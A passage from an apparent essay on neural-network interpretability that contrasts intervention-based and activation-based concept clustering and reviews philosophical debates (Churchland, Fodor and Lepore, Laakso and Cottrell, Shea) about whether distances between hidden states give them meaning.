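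Two concepts are close in this tree if changing the same neurons brings them out, whereas in a tree of activations they are close if the model's hidden states are similar when it reads or writes about them. A neuron that is active for both concepts but affects neither should therefore count in a tree of activations but not in this one. Every chosen neuron counts equally, so a feature can't dominate just because its activations vary more. The distance also ignores the direction of the change. If one concept required raising 256 neurons and its opposite required lowering the same ones, the two would be at distance 0, even though their activations might be far apart.

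The two kinds of tree aren't fully independent, because the search starts from neurons whose activity differs between texts with and without the concept, and it scales the changes by that difference. Also, a neuron that can produce a concept may not be one the model relies on when it writes about the concept unprompted. Switching off each set of neurons during ordinary writing would test that. Even so, these clusters are closer to evidence of use than clusters of activations, because the method selects neurons for their effect on the output.

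### Do distances give a hidden state its meaning?

Philosophers have argued since the early 1990s about what makes a hidden state stand for anything. Paul Churchland proposed that a state's content lies in its position relative to the network's other states. On this view, the state for "dog" would mean what it does partly because it is near the state for "wolf" and far from the state for "truck", and a dendrogram would be a rough map of the network's meanings.

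Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that two networks, or two brains, have different units, so they share no space in which to compare positions. To match up the dimensions, one would already have to know what each stands for, which is what the theory was meant to explain. Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell replied by comparing distances instead of positions. Even if two networks have different numbers of hidden units, one can measure the distance between each network's states for every pair of inputs, then correlate the two sets of distances. They found similar distances in networks that had learned the same categories from differently coded inputs and with different numbers of hidden units.

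This is a good way to compare networks but a less convincing account of content, because the single-pixel networks had the right distances for the wrong reason. Dujmović and colleagues note that someone who defines content by distances can accept that such networks share content with the brain. A better reply is to include more inputs, since the pixel networks behave quite differently when the pixel is removed. But then the degree of shared content depends on which inputs the analyst includes.

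Another problem is that rescaling the hidden states, as in the earlier two-layer example, changes the distances between them without changing the network's behavior. It would be odd if this changed what the states mean. Churchland's defenders could solve this by measuring the distance between states by how differently they affect later layers, but an ordinary dendrogram doesn't use such distances.

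Nicholas Shea ties content to success at a task, and argues that clusters of hidden states can carry content when they explain how a network classifies new examples correctly. A new picture of a bird produces a hidden state among those of earlier bird pictures, and the later layers process it the same way. On this view, the pixel networks' clusters plausibly stand for pixel positions, because those positions explain both why the networks succeed and why they fail without the pixel.

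The grammar networks are a harder case for Shea, because the larger one succeeded without forming one cluster per node. He could reply that several clusters can carry the same content, as synonyms do, if the later computation treats them alike. He would also have to concede that small differences within a cluster, such as those that depend on the opening letter, can carry content of their own.

The gap between clusters helps to explain why the network is reliable, even if the later layers need only a boundary. Suppose they classify every state above 0 as a bird. States at −0.1 and 0.1 then get different labels, while states at 0.1 and 10 get the same one, so clusters seem to play no part. But if the birds lie near 10 and the mammals near −10, an unusual bird at 7 is still safely on the right side.
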